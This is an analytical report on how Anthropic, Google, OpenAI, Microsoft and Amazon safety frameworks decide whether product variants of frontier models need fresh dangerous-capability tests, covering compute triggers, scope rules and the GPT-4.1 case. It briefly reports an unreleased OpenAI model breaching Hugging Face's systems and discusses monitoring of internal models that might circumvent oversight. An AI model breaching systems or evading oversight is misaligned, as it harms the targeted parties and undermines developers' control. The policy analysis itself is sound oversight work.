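# Fine-tuned and distilled product versions of frontier AI models under developers' safety frameworks

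## Product versions of frontier models and how safety frameworks test a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training one is so expensive that a developer makes only a few and adapts each to many uses, such as answering questions in a search engine, drafting documents in an office suite, writing code or running on a phone. The original is the parent model. A variant is a model the developer makes from the parent, usually for one product, by training the parent further, training a second model to copy its outputs or compressing its weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model produces).

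Since September 2023, several developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company tests its models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it does when a model proves dangerously capable. A test result holds for the model tested, but much of what people use is a variant of that model. This raises the question of whether the variant needs its own dangerous-capability tests or can rely on the original model's results.

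### How one model becomes many products

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. The developer runs the ordinary training procedure on the finished parent, using perhaps several thousand legal questions with good answers. The model predicts each answer, and software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The result is a model of the same size and design with somewhat different weights. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than training the parent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a forerunner of ChatGPT and gives figures for both steps. Training the parent, GPT-3, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one unit is a day's work for a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second). Fine-tuning it on human-written examples took 4.9, or about 0.13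 percent as much.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts instead of on example answers. The developer supplies the parent model, a set of tasks and a way to grade attempts. For a coding product, the grader can be a set of software tests. The model tries each task many times, and training makes the steps that led to working programs more likely. The model gets better at that kind of task without changing size. In the GPT-3 case, this stage took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6 percent of the parent's training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its model V3 into the reasoning model R1 in 2025, roughly 5 percent of the 2.8 million used for V3 itself. At the frontier, reinforcement learning runs have become large projects. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)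 disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's newest models and a hold on its largest planned run. The company gave no costs, but its decision to announce the pause suggests that this stage is a substantial part of development.

In distillation the parent serves as a teacher. The developer runs it over a large body of text or questions, records its answers or its probabilities for each next word, and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce them. The result is a new set of weights, cheaper and faster to run, with part of the parent's ability. A common rule of thumb gives the cost. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and merely running a model takes about 2. A parent with N weights that learned from D tokens therefore cost about 6ND. A student with n weights that learns from d tokens costs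 6nd, plus 2Nd for running the parent over the same tokens. As a share of the parent's training, that is

(d/D) × (n/N + 1/3).

Distilling a student model a tenth of the parent's size, on a tenth as much text, takes about 4 percent of the compute used to train the parent. Running the parent as the teacher accounts for more than three-quarters of that.

Quantization needs little or no training. The developer takes the finished weights, commonly stored at 16 bits each, and rounds them to 8 or 4 bits. At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35 and fits on cheaper hardware. In *GPTQ* (2022), Frantar and colleagues compressed a model of 175 billion weights in about four chip-hours, a negligible fraction of the computing time needed to train it. Developers aim to get the same behavior at a lower price, though rounding always loses some precision.

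Adding tools to a model does not change its weights. The developer connects the model to a search engine, a programming environment or a store of files, and writes instructions for using them. This takes engineering time but no training. A product that differs from its parent only in its tools is not a variant in the strict sense, but it raises the same question, because some dangers that developers test for depend on tools. For instance, one definition of the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown security flaws by itself. A model could reach that level by gaining a new tool, without any change to its weights.

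Products often combine these methods. In March 2025, Google launched AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, with a custom version of Gemini 2.0. The same month, Microsoft announced Researcher, an agent in its office suite that connects OpenAI's deep research model to a company's own files and mail. The deep research model is a version of o3 trained for web browsing. OpenAI's codex-1, from May 2025, is o3 after further reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Google distilled Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on phones, from larger Gemini models and quantized it to 4 bits.

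### From threat to system card

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that all twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, nine say when tests must take place, and seven commit the company to tests that do not underestimate the model's abilities. The wording varies considerably, but the frameworks usually start with a threat, then move to tests, safeguards, a decision, and a published report. OpenAI describes these steps in enough detail to follow each one.

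The sequence starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's threshold is harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks an ability if the ability could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it, the harm would be severe, people could not already do the same with older tools, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to undo. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI tracks abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

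The company then sets capability thresholds for each area, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to novices, people with only a basic technical background, in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention once connected to the equipment. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models need them during development. Google's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level, which METR quotes Google as defining as a level at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

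The next step is a screening test, a short and mostly automated check of whether the model needs closer study. OpenAI uses a suite of "Scalable Evaluations", each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), these evaluations are needed because models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and testing has to keep pace. The tests are meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so testers use the most powerful settings, the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and use tools) and a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request. Developers may have to make that version specially, so the tested model and the product can have different weights even when the product is the parent model itself. OpenAI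 treats any single round of such tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A full capability assessment is the complete set of dangerous-capability tests and expert review that a framework prescribes. At OpenAI, every model within the framework's scope takes an automated suite of tests. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reads the results and decides whether it wants more evidence. If the scores stay below the indicative levels, the group may conclude that the model is not High and require no further testing. Only some models go through the additional "Deep Dives", which consist of attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help, studies in a biology laboratory, and assessments by outside organizations. A developer that says it "tested a model under its framework" may therefore have done a few automated runs or months of expert work.

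If a model crosses a threshold, the developer uses safeguards to keep it from causing harm. These include trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, and limits on who gets access. Security controls protect the weights from theft. OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to severe harm with a measure against it and estimates the remaining risk. The company expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those from earlier releases. This saves considerable effort on a variant, provided the old safeguards still work on the changed model.

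The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, further testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the release decision, and a board committee oversees it. The developer then publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card, reporting the model's safety tests at release. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", and by April 2025 it had done so for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Deep research is a product version of o3, so OpenAI has published a system card for at least one variant.

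GPT-6 Astra went through these steps in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity and began monitoring all of its tool use, in addition to training and tests. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the finding: with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) presents strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions as the response to the model's new capability. Astra can now serve as a parent model, and every variant of it starts from a model above the highest threshold.

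Anthropic's policy has moved away from a test-and-release cycle for each model. Its first version, from 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of protections matched to levels of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause if it could not put the next set in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry and will not promise to do alone. It also introduces Risk Reports, which assess capabilities, threats and safeguards together for the company's models at a given date. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that a developer might cover a broad category of models with one analysis instead of writing a new one for each release. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026),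 on the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, runs to about sixty pages and concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2". The section on all other models takes up roughly one page.

### The frameworks in force

Frameworks change quickly, so a claim about what one requires is of little use without a version number. These were the newest versions from the three developers with the longest-running frameworks.

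| Developer | Framework | Version and date | Name for its thresholds | Where results appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Capability or usage thresholds | Risk Reports, system cards |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels | Safety reports, model cards |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | High, Critical | System cards |
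| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Risk tiers 1 to 3 | Model Reports, system cards |

Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026. Most of the revisions were small, but version 3.3 changed how the company updates its account of an individual model's risks between regular reports, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). On 2 December, the company's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current.

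OpenAI's position is less settled. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* exists to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, and when it came out, OpenAI said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned continuing work on a framework for safety during training. OpenAI appears not to have published version 3 of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

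The delay matters because version 2's table of thresholds requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the revision. OpenAI did not ignore the rule, since it paused part of its training and described new controls in its August post. But it developed its standard for Critical models outside the framework, which was supposed to contain that standard.

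The other nine companies on METR's list are Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Several of them build products on other companies' models as well as their own, so a variant and its parent can fall under different frameworks.

### Four questions about a variant

Four questions determine how a variant is handled under any of these policies. The first is whether the policy covers the variant. A policy can apply to every model a company releases, only to frontier models, or, as at OpenAI, to any new or updated release with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards do not address.

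A re-test trigger is the condition under which a developer must assess a changed model again. It can be based on effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and serves as a proxy for capability. In Anthropic's example, using three times the computation three times as efficiently gives a ninefold increase in effective compute. Most product work adds very little by this measure. Fine-tuning that adds 0.13 percent to the parent model's computation will not reach a trigger set at a multiple of effective compute, however much it improves the model's skill at finding security flaws. A trigger based on measured ability avoids this problem, but it requires running a test to find out whether the model must be assessed again.

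Inheritance means treating a variant as covered by its parent's results or safeguards without fully assessing the variant itself. If the parent was below a capability threshold, the developer assumes that the changes did not lift the variant over it. If the parent was above the threshold, the capability is already known, and the developer assumes that the safeguards survived the changes. Trained refusals are stored in the model's weights, which fine-tuning alters. External filters and monitoring are separate from the weights, but they protect the variant only if the product team connects them to the new service.

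Either the product group that made a variant or a central safety group could decide whether the safety framework covers it. The product group knows best what it changed, but it has a launch date to meet. A central safety group is more independent, but it sees only the cases that reach it. OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group the final word when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, but this works only if someone notices that the coverage is unclear.

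## Which models each framework covers

A framework's re-test triggers and capability thresholds apply to a variant only if it falls within the framework's scope, and developers define that scope differently. Google and Amazon cover frontier models. OpenAI's main framework covers releases that could plausibly reach a new danger threshold, while Anthropic covers everything it has released to the public. Microsoft follows legal definitions of a frontier model and adds its own rule for heavily fine-tuned models. One company's framework could therefore cover a small coding model that another's would exclude.

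### Frontier models, measured against the developer's own best

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines which models count as frontier models in its glossary, while its "Scope" section mostly describes the kinds of risk that concern the company. Google lists some general properties of a frontier model, such as a large training data set, a wide range of tasks and "high-impact capabilities", a term the glossary does not define. Google adds that a frontier model's general capabilities in reasoning and in acting as an agent "near or exceed those of other Google models".

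The phrase "other Google models" presumably refers to Google's most capable models, since Google elsewhere discusses models not on the frontier separately. Read literally, the phrase would include even its weakest models, and almost any new model would qualify. Google gives no figure for how close to its most capable models a new model must be.

This standard moves, whereas the Critical Capability Levels describe fixed abilities. Suppose we could express capability as a single number. Let F be the capability of Google's best model, m the distance within which another model still counts as near, and T the level at which a model becomes dangerous. A model with capability c is on the frontier if

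c ≥ F − m.

Suppose a model is dangerous if it scores at least T, and counts as a frontier model if it scores within m of Google's best model, which scores F. As long as F − m is below T, every dangerous model is also a frontier model. Once F exceeds T by more than m, a model can be dangerous without counting as a frontier model. For example, if T is 80 and m is 10, a model that scores 85 is a frontier model when Google's best scores 88, but not when the best reaches 100, though it is as dangerous as before. Specialized variants make this problem worse, because a model can be excellent at finding security flaws but unremarkable in general.

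Little changes when a model that Google has already released stops meeting the definition of a frontier model, since Google assessed it while it was on the frontier. But the glossary does not settle whether a later variant of a former frontier model keeps its parent's status, for example if a product group trains a two-year-old model on security work.

Google counts checkpoints (saved states of a model) and versions as a single model when one "foundational training run" is primarily the source of their base capabilities. Most fine-tuned and quantized variants easily fit this description, as does a variant made with a modest amount of reinforcement learning. The framework therefore clearly covers these variants of a current frontier model. Google promises additional testing for new versions, and a separate rule on capability changes determines how much.

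The word "primarily" will become harder to apply as developers do more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 clearly derives from V3, because its extra training was small compared with the original run. The relationship would be less clear if a later stage of training used as much compute as the original run and taught the model most of its useful skills. Google's reference to *base* capabilities suggests that skills learned later do not affect a model's identity. On that reading, even a heavily retrained variant would remain a version of its parent.

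The definition fits distilled models poorly. A model's training run normally means the run that produced its weights, and a student model has its own weights and its own run. If that run is its "foundational" one, the student is a separate model and has to qualify as a frontier model by itself. A small distilled model for phones would then probably be neither a version of a frontier model nor a frontier model itself. The wording also allows a less usual reading, in which the teacher's training counts as the student's foundational run on the grounds that the student's abilities come from it through the teacher's answers.

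Only one sentence in the framework's section on risk assessment still applies to such a model. Under it, Google "may" apply its check for material capability changes to models not on the frontier, to find out whether they need a full capability assessment. This is sensible, and Google may well do it routinely. But Google isn't required to, so it could release a distilled model without the check and still comply with the framework.

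Google's approach covers more of the products that add tools to an unchanged model. When Google tests a parent model, it tries to use suitable scaffolding and computing power to capture the abilities of systems that developers will probably build with that model. The parent's assessment could therefore cover a search product, provided the testers foresaw roughly what the product group would build.

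Coverage also depends on the kind of release. Google promises a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to anyone outside the company. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance body would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached a threshold.

The scope clause in Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework is less precise. The framework applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon", but its main text does not define a frontier model. Amazon describes the risks the framework addresses as unique to such models as they grow in size and capability, which could suggest that it covers only the company's largest models.

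In practice Amazon has gone further. After reporting on its Premier model, it evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite, whose name marks it as a lighter member of its family. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as one of the most capable reasoning models in the Nova 2.0 series and notes that Amazon made it generally available. Amazon evidently did not treat "Lite" as a reason for exemption. Without a definition, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework required this evaluation or Amazon volunteered it.

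The words "developed by Amazon" clearly exclude a model that Amazon only hosts for another company, but it is less clear whether they exclude one that Amazon has fine-tuned. Amazon lists training its models to withstand malicious fine-tuning among its safeguards. This treats fine-tuning by customers as a threat to the parent model's protections, but leaves open whether Amazon would ever assess the resulting model.

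### Releases that could reach a new threshold

Under section 3.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. Coverage therefore doesn't depend entirely on whether a model is called "frontier". A deployment is a model as people will use it, with particular tools, features and conditions of access, so a product can come into scope without any change to its weights.

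The rule requires the developer to make two judgments before the prescribed tests begin. The first is whether the release could plausibly reach a threshold, although the tests would be the best evidence of that. The second is whether an earlier Safeguards Report addresses the risk. Such a report describes how harm could arise in one particular deployment, so reusing it for another product means judging that harm could arise there in much the same ways.

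The second judgment can, oddly, weaken the case for new cybersecurity tests of a variant when its parent is more dangerous. If the parent is below High in cybersecurity, a variant that might reach High presents a new risk and falls within the rule. GPT-6 Astra is already Critical in cybersecurity. If an existing report adequately addresses that risk for a variant of Astra, the general rule gives no reason to reassess the variant's cyber abilities, although the rule could still apply if the variant might reach a new threshold in biology. Whether this is reasonable depends on how well the existing report fits the variant.

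OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments. The examples are illustrative, so a release that matches none of them can still be covered under the general rule.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally. It gives o1 and o3 as examples but does not define "frontier model". A fine-tuned or distilled version is covered on this basis only if OpenAI considers that version itself a frontier model, regardless of whether its parent is one.

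Agentic systems are models that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal. OpenAI's framework covers an agentic system if it substantially advances the capability frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. A research agent could qualify even if the underlying model's weights are unchanged, because its tools and scaffolding may provide the advance. An agent that only brings existing abilities to a new office product would not qualify under this criterion.

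**Changed conditions.** An existing model comes back into scope if a significant change in deployment makes its Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples are releasing the weights, adding significant features and enabling fine-tuning. The fine-tuning example applies to OpenAI's decision to let customers fine-tune a model and includes no commitment to assess each resulting model separately.

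OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This example is the most directly relevant to variants, but it is also the hardest to apply, because developers have to test a model to discover an unexpected increase. Some testing must therefore come before they decide whether the framework covers the model, and Section 3.2 does not specify that testing.

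The word "unexpectedly" is also awkward, because a product group that trains a model intensively on cybersecurity tasks expects a large improvement in cybersecurity. Read narrowly, the example would cover a chat model that accidentally became good at hacking but not a hacking tool that worked as planned. The general rule should still cover the hacking tool if it has a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold. A footnote to the example discusses variants of parent models below High, but it is relevant mainly to the inheritance of results.

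OpenAI defined coverage differently in its post of 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. It now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is "of Sol capability or higher" (Sol is another OpenAI model). It requires its strictest security for work involving "Astra or cyber models". These rules concern work inside the company, and they treat variants more simply than section 3.2 does. Staff who train a new version of Astra can tell that the security rule applies without a forecast about thresholds. The same rule covers weaker models that specialize in cybersecurity.

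In its September guidelines, OpenAI used yet another unit, the training run, and argued that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A product variant made by such a run would come under review during training. The guidelines would not affect a variant made by light fine-tuning.

### Every model in public use

Anthropic has the broadest rule for released models. Under section 3.1 of version 3.4, each Risk Report covers all models that are publicly deployed on the report's coverage date. The rule has no exemption for small models or for models behind the frontier. A publicly deployed distilled model is therefore covered on the same terms as its parent, and Anthropic has to document the model's evaluations, results and safeguards.

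A model can be in scope and still get little individual attention, as most models did in the August report's misalignment chapter. Anthropic expects to analyze similar models together, as long as it justifies the grouping. Grouping makes sense for a quantized copy whose scores match the original's, but it is harder to justify for a variant with extra training in a dangerous field, because that training makes the two models dissimilar.

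The rule can also take months to cover a new variant. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication. A variant released just after a coverage date would miss that report and might not appear in one for about seven months. If Anthropic withdrew it before the next coverage date, the rule would not require any Risk Report to include it. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis sooner when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has analyzed publicly, but most variants will not meet that condition. Their system cards, if they have them, are the more timely source.

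The scope is much narrower for models that only Anthropic's staff use. The company covers such a model if it could pose risks from automated research or high-stakes misalignment significantly greater than those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The internal test does not cover chemical or biological weapons. An in-house variant for biology research could contain unusually extensive knowledge of pathogens and remain out of scope until its release, provided it was no more autonomous than its predecessors. The omission is less worrying because Anthropic can control its employees' access far better than the public's, but anyone who stole the weights would also get that knowledge.

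### Legal definitions and computing power

Microsoft calls its policy the Frontier Governance Framework, a name OpenAI later gave its second document. Under the February 2026 text, Microsoft first screens models with a "leading indicator assessment", a set of benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, long-context reasoning and advanced software engineering. A model that shows frontier capabilities then goes through a deeper assessment of specific dangers.

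Microsoft screens any model that is subject to frontier-model requirements under applicable laws, and it names the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also screens models that it has substantially fine-tuned, whether the base model is its own or another company's. Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it uses more than a third as much computation as training the base model did. If the other company has not disclosed how much computation it used, Microsoft sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations.

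Well-documented variants fall far short of these limits. OpenAI's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on GPT-3 took about 65 petaflop/s-days, while a third of GPT-3's original training would have been 1,213 petaflop/s-days, almost 19 times as much. To reach the same one-third limit, DeepSeek would have needed more than six times the chip-hours it spent on R1. The fallback limit is about 38,600 petaflop/s-days, more than ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. A product group at Microsoft could do a great deal of specialized training on a partner's model before this clause required a screening test.

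The fallback is stricter than the main rule if the undisclosed parent model took more than 10^25 operations to train, and more lenient if it took fewer. Neither rule applies to a distilled model that starts with fresh weights, because it is not a fine-tuned copy of another model. Whether Microsoft must screen such a model depends on the laws.

Microsoft says it keeps the scope narrow because it develops and uses a wide range of models and optimizes many of them for speed and efficiency more than for advanced capabilities. Those models remain subject to the company's general AI governance program. This is a fair reason to exempt a fast summarizing model from months of expert study, but a weaker reason to skip an automated screen, which takes little effort, for a model with moderate training in a risky field. Even the screen might miss such a model, since its benchmarks measure general abilities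 and a specialized model may score modestly on them.

OpenAI's second framework also takes its scope from the law, covering frontier models as California law defines them and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI applies the framework's process to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

The two OpenAI frameworks differ in the harms they cover as well as in how they define a model. The newer document extends to much smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

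A variant can therefore fall under only one of the frameworks. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework, unlike the newer document, does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A distilled model that took little computation to train but might reach the High threshold in biology belongs under the Preparedness Framework, even if it is too small to meet the legal definitions. A large model with no realistic prospect of reaching a new capability threshold could fall under the newer document alone. Which frameworks apply will often depend on how the statutes count the computation in a modified model.

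### Product groups and research laboratories

None of these policies sets a different rule for models from a product group. Google compares a model with other Google models and makes no exception for those developed outside Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Amazon likewise refer to the company's models as a whole. Microsoft distinguishes its own models from those of other companies but does not distinguish among its own teams. A developer therefore cannot take a model out of scope simply by having its search or office software division train it.

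The criteria nevertheless affect research laboratories and product groups unequally. The laboratories make the large general models that every scope clause is meant to cover. Product groups tend to want models that are cheap to run and good at a particular job. These models often fall below a general capability threshold, and training them rarely takes close to a third of the computation used to train the parent model.

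| Framework | What the developer assesses | Test for coverage | Position of variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 3.1 | A model, including its versions | General capabilities near or above those of other Google models | Versions share the parent's identity; for distilled models off the frontier, Google "may" run a check |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, 2 | A deployment | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold with risks that no Safeguards Report addresses | Updates and distilled models count if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly |
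| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | A model | Californian and EU legal definitions | Depends on the legal definitions |
| Anthropic, 3.4 | All models in scope on a given date | Public deployment, or significantly greater risk from certain internal models | Every public variant counts; Anthropic may analyze similar ones together |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | A model | Legal definitions, or fine-tuning above a third of the parent's computation | Most lightly fine-tuned variants fall below the compute limit |
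| Amazon | A model developed by Amazon | "Frontier", without a definition | No explicit rule on distilled models; Amazon has assessed a "Lite" model |

### The dispute over GPT-4.1

The meaning of "frontier" became a practical issue on April 14, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". The current version of the Preparedness Framework is dated the following day, so its scope clause reflects OpenAI's thinking around the time of the release, although the clause was not yet in force.

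Parts of the AI community criticized the decision, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. GPT-4.1's gains in capability gave the critics a reasonable case. In OpenAI's own testing, it scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real faults in open-source software. Repairing code takes some of the same skills as finding its weaknesses, and cybersecurity is one of the areas that OpenAI tracks. A gain of that size does not show that GPT-4.1 was dangerous, but readers of a system card would want OpenAI to examine it.

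The company's other releases that spring make the omission look stranger. In February, OpenAI (2025) had published a system card for GPT-4.5, then its largest and most knowledgeable model. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* reported that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks. Two days after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI (2025) issued a joint card for o3 and o4-mini, so the smaller model in a family could also have one. Nor did OpenAI reserve system cards for models that raised new concerns, since it published the GPT-4.5 card despite finding no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models.

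OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the model built on the safety work for GPT-4o and performed about as well as GPT-4o in the company's standard safety evaluations. He acknowledged a notable improvement, but Maginative quotes him as saying that GPT-4.1 "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence" and adds no new modalities or ways of interacting with it.

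Heidecke's best argument is the comparison with o3. When OpenAI updated the Preparedness Framework in April, it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If o3 was below the thresholds and GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 in every relevant respect, then GPT-4.1 was below them too. But Heidecke's claim was about general intelligence, and a model can be weaker overall but stronger at a particular task. GPT-4.1's parity with GPT-4o on standard safety evaluations does not rule this out, because a model can refuse dangerous requests as reliably as its predecessor while being more capable.

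On the evidence from 2025, OpenAI was probably right that GPT-4.1 posed no severe risk. But its original answer, that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, was a poor reason for publishing no safety results. Frontier status affects whether the Preparedness Framework applies to a model, but in version 2 OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments". A widely used model can be a major deployment without being the most capable one, and GPT-4.1 became more widely available when OpenAI added it to ChatGPT.

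GPT-4.1 would have been treated differently under other developers' current rules. Google's definition would probably have covered a model in GPT-4.1's position, because GPT-4.1 beat OpenAI's largest model at coding and Google only requires a frontier model to come close to other models. Under Microsoft's rules, coverage would have depended on the amount of computation and the legal definitions. Under Anthropic's rule, the next Risk Report would have had to cover GPT-4.1 if the model was still in public use on the coverage date.

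## How much a model must change before it is tested again

A framework can cover a variant without requiring a full capability assessment of it. Developers change their models often, and an assessment can take months of expert work, so each company needs a rule for which changes require a new one. Some rules are numerical and require new tests once training computation has grown by a set multiple or a set time has passed. Others require new tests if the developer judges the new version to be materially more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI started with numerical rules in 2023 and have since moved toward judgment.

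### Effective compute and the calendar

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. The compute rule suited new and larger training runs, while the three-month rule was meant to cover improvements that use little compute, such as fine-tuning.

The fourfold interval made sense because Anthropic's early testing method also included a "6× buffer", a margin between the level at which tests should raise an alarm and the level at which a model would be dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D. The alarm is then set at D/6. If a model is just below that level, its effective compute can grow fourfold before the next test, to at most 4D/6, or two-thirds of the dangerous level. The next test then raises the alarm in time, as long as effective compute is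 a good guide to dangerous ability.

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but replaced the three-month cycle with six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Post-training is everything after the parent model's main training run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company said the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This concern is serious because a quarterly deadline favors tests that teams can finish in a quarter, and repeating a weak test twice as often reveals little more about a model.

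However, the change meant that a variant released just after a round of tests could be in use for six months before the next round. If releases are spread evenly over time, the average wait doubles from six weeks to three months, and a product version may well have a successor by then. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it considered the science of evaluations too immature to predict how large the margin should be. This left the fourfold interval without the calculation that had supported it.

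Anthropic also stopped specifying that testers use 1 percent of compute for elicitation (drawing out what a model can do). Product work can easily exceed that figure, as DeepSeek's work on R1 did, so a product group can use more compute to improve a skill than the parent model's testers used to look for it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a lower multiple as part of a broader commitment. OpenAI would run evaluations as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. A fine-tune that changed capabilities non-trivially therefore called for tests even if it added far too little compute to reach a doubling, though such a change could be hard to notice. OpenAI's preparedness team had to report on risk levels every month, which gave it a regular occasion to look,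 but the company set no rule for which fine-tuned versions the team should examine.

Computation alone was an inadequate guide, as one of OpenAI's example scenarios shows. In that scenario, the preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting models, and as a result forecasts that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The discovery would not have triggered a rule based only on effective compute, because a prompting technique uses no training computation.

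### Why a fine-tune rarely trips a compute trigger

The arithmetic is simple. Set the parent's effective compute at 1. Suppose that later training uses a share f of the parent's computation, and that each unit of this later training is worth k units of the original. The variant's effective compute is then

1 + kf,

and it reaches a trigger set at a multiple m only if kf is at least m − 1.

The cases below are based on the computation used to train GPT-3 and DeepSeek's models, with chip-hours as a rough measure for DeepSeek. The last two columns give the value of k at which the training would have reached a twofold or fourfold trigger.

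| Later training | Share of parent's computation (f) | Effective compute if k = 1 | k needed for twofold | k needed for fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, human-written examples only | 0.13% | 1.001 | 743 | 2,229 |
| GPT-3, examples and reinforcement learning | 1.8% | 1.018 | 56 | 168 |
| DeepSeek V3 into R1 | about 5% | 1.05 | 19 | 57 |

If later training is only as productive per unit of compute as the original run, none of these cases comes close to triggering a new test. Even R1's training would have had to be 57 times as productive per unit as V3's to count as a fourfold rise.

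For some skills, fine-tuning may well be that productive. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A preference for helpful answers does not measure dangerous ability, but the result shows that the amount of compute used in fine-tuning poorly predicts its effect. A developer could try to correct for this by choosing k to match the variant's measured gain in ability, but it would have to test the variant first.

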